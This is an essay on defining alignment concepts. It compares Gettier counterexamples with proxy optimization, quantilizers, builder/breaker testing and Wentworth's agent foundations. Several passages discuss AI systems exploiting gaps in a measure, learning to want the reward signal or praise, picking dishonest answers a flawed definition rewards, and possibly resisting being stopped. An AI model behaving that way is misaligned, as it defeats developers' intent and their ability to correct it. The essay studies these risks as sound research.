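Zagzebski's recipe produces counterexamples to a definition of knowledge by keeping its conditions satisfied while changing something they don't control, until the person is right only by luck. Strong optimization can similarly produce a high score on a measure without the quality it was meant to track.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, studies a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which the value of a situation depends on many features and a measure includes only some of them. In a simple example, happiness x and beauty y both matter, and the total value is x + y. Neither can be below zero, and limited resources require that

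2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best outcome is about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the world starts with 3 units of each, for a total of 6, and a system then maximizes only happiness because nobody can measure beauty. The world ends up with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a general result of this kind. In their model, every feature uses resources, and increasing any measured feature always raises the score. If a system reaches the highest possible score, every unmeasured feature is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could reduce an unmeasured feature, use the freed resources to increase a measured one, and score higher.

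Both problems arise because the stated condition can hold without the thing people wanted, and both can be solved by a condition that rules this out. Zagzebski's recipe for counterexamples can't begin if a definition's conditions guarantee truth, and an adversary can't learn a secret from a radio signal if the two have zero mutual information. The problems also lead to similar dilemmas. Zagzebski's opponents must choose between a condition so strict that it threatens to leave people with almost no knowledge and one that lets in luck. Neth thinks that anyone who applies decision theory must choose between a broad account of value that nobody can write down and a narrow one that fails when a system maximizes it.

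But a single Gettier case refutes a definition, however rare such cases are, whereas a measure with gaps can still be worth using. If the world in Neth's example starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, maximizing happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25, a small improvement even though all the beauty is gone. Neth therefore adds a condition that guarantees the result is worse than the starting point. Some unmeasured feature must start above its minimum, and every possible situation with that feature at its minimum must be worse than the starting point. The condition holds if the world starts with 3 units of each, but not if it starts with 2.

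A Gettier case needs only to be possible to refute a definition of knowledge, but an AI system can exploit a gap in a definition only if it can bring about a situation where the definition fails. Developers can sometimes prevent the system from doing that, and they can stop optimizing when results get worse. They therefore have an easier problem than philosophers, who can't rescue a definition by considering fewer cases.

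In another respect, developers are worse off, because a search for the highest-scoring answer can make a rare error common. Gettier cases arise by accident, so most people are seldom in one. But suppose a definition of honesty is right about 999,999 of every million answers a model could give. If the system chooses the answer with the highest score, and the definition's one mistake raises a dishonest answer's score above the rest, the system will choose that answer every time.

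### An illustration with invented numbers

The argument needs only to make success unlikely, so one can accept parts of it. Suppose that a concept like knowledge has a 5% chance of ever getting an adequate definition, and any other concept has a 60% chance. If there is an 80% probability that an alignment concept is like knowledge in the relevant way, its chance of an adequate definition is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.16

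or 16%. If the probability of likeness is only 30%, the chance is

0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.435

or 43.5%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but these show why the third premise matters so much. Two people can agree completely about the history of epistemology and still differ by a factor of nearly three about alignment.

The answer also depends on how many definitions developers need. The table assumes that either all three concepts are like knowledge or none are, and that the chances of defining each one are otherwise independent.

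| Definitions needed | Likeness 80% probable | Likeness 30% probable |
|---|---|---|
| One particular concept | 16% | 43.5% |
| Any one of the three | 30% | 70% |
| All three | 4% | 15% |

If a safe system required good definitions of honesty, manipulation and shutdown behaviour, the outlook would be much worse than if a good definition of shutdown behaviour could make up for the lack of the other two.

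The 60% is also subject to selection bias, and is too high if it comes from thinking of famous successes. Replacing it with 20% makes the chance of successfully defining one concept 8% if the concept has an 80% chance of being like knowledge, and 15.5% if it has a 30% chance. Someone who rejects the comparison with knowledge therefore still needs a reason to expect success.

### Other ways to proceed

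Wentworth plans to look for formulas that have the right consequences, rather than definitions that fit people's judgments about cases. Physicists trust their concept of force because it obeys a simple law relating it to mass and acceleration, even though people also use "force" for persuasion and police departments. In *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth expects the right formula for a concept to appear in many different settings, so researchers should be able to find the same formula in several of them. The search quickly leads to more basic concepts, such as goals, optimization and models of the world.

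This method avoids endless adjustment to cases like Gerald's barn, and it is closer to what Turing did than to what epistemologists did. But having theorems isn't enough. Correlation is a precise concept with many theorems, and the engineer who relied on it still leaked most of a secret. Someone had to notice that data can be uncorrelated with a secret and still reveal information about it.

Abram Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* (2022) uses counterexamples to test whole plans for a safe AI instead of definitions. It extends the back-and-forth that Christiano and colleagues used on eliciting latent knowledge. A "builder" states a plan's assumptions, and a "breaker" attacks them. The builder tries to show that a system will be safe, and needs to define terms like "agent" or "belief" only when the argument can't proceed without them.

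A plan can also have a kind of safety margin. Suppose researchers have three arguments that a system is safe, each resting on a different pair of the same three assumptions. If only one assumption is false, the argument that doesn't depend on it still holds.

It helps to have a second person look for counterexamples to a definition. In the comments on Muehlhauser's essay on moral theory, a reader wrote that Nozick's definition of knowledge "completely nails it", having found no case that it got wrong. Another reader soon supplied one, and the first withdrew the claim.

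One critic of Demski's proposal objected that it makes researchers abandon promising ideas because of speculative dangers. Suppose developers reward an agent for approaching diamonds. A breaker will say that the agent might learn to want the reward signal rather than diamonds. The critic thinks this may depend on facts about training that experiments could reveal, so researchers shouldn't rush to a more complicated plan. Demski answered that a builder can make that argument in reply, and that a counterexample needn't be conclusive. The method also allows for probabilities, so a builder can argue that a danger is unlikely. That answers the objection in principle, but philosophers' habits with Gettier cases suggest that people find it hard not to treat a vivid counterexample as a refutation.

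Demski's example of a good result is the quantilizer, which limits how hard a system optimizes. It starts with a distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as those a human worker might take. It ranks them by an imperfect measure and picks at random from, say, the best 1%. No action can then be more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original distribution. If the worker would cause a disaster once in a million actions, the quantilizer will do so at most once in 10,000. This guarantee doesn't require a definition of "disaster", as long as disasters are rare in the original distribution. However, the system seldom does much better than a worker on a very good day, and the risk adds up over many decisions.

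Neth suggests a looser version in which people let a system optimize until they notice that things are getting worse, then stop it and look for a better measure. This requires that they notice in time and that the system does not resist being stopped. The second requirement depends on some progress with shutdown behaviour.

Another possibility is to leave a concept undefined and state principles that are true of it, as Williamson does with knowledge. For honesty, one principle might be that an honest agent never asserts what it believes to be false, and another that it corrects any false impression it notices it has created. Such principles are good for detecting failures, since an agent that breaks one isn't honest. They are much less useful as a target, because a system may satisfy all of them in a way that nobody intended, and optimization makes this more likely.

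Finally, developers can train a system on examples without writing a definition. People learn most words this way, and an imperfect rule is often good enough for them. One of Muehlhauser's readers pointed out that a rule for identifying fish that is right 99% of the time and excludes whales works well for someone with a fish allergy. But this example assumes that his meals aren't chosen for being exceptions to the rule.

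Examples also leave open what a system has learned. Someone who has seen only dark clay and light sand could have learned about either colour or drainage. Similarly, praise for good answers fits both the lesson "be helpful" and the lesson "do whatever earns praise". The praise can't rule out the second lesson, though, as Demski stresses, this is not a prediction that a system will learn it. Learning from examples thus replaces the problem of writing a definition with that of finding out which definition the system has, in effect, adopted.

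### Cheap proofs and expensive judgements

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and computer programs can check the proofs. This removes one obstacle to Wentworth's plan. A researcher with ten candidate definitions of corrigibility might now be able to work out in a week, rather than over a career, which of them are equivalent, which have the desired consequences, and what an ideal agent would do under each.

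This should catch mistakes like some of those made in the past. For example, an AI asked to find the policy that maximizes Harms's formula for empowerment might well have discovered that the formula rewards ruining the world.

Nayebi's guarantee of truthfulness has a different weakness. Its proofs define truthfulness as literal truth and use no other account of honesty, so even if they are flawless, they cannot show that literal truth falls short of honesty. Smith's argument for the Church–Turing thesis likewise combines a theorem that a machine could check with a premise about effective methods that someone has to judge.

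AI systems can make such judgements too, but it is harder to tell when they are right. The model that judged Drucker and Mahowald's counterexamples was more lenient than the human raters. Newer models may come closer to the human average, but there is no clear average to match on a case that divides people evenly. Using a model to check a definition of honesty also risks circularity. Developers want the definition partly because they can't yet tell whether the model is honest, so they can't simply rely on its judgement that the definition is correct.

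A more promising use of AI is to make the human judgement easier. Many people who can't see what is wrong with a formula can recognize a bad outcome when someone describes it. Developers could ask several models to find the worst behaviour that a definition permits, and show people the results. This would have worked for Harms's formula, since everyone agrees that ruining the world is bad. It is less likely to work for manipulation, because the worst behaviour that a faulty definition permits may be a kind of influence that people don't mind.
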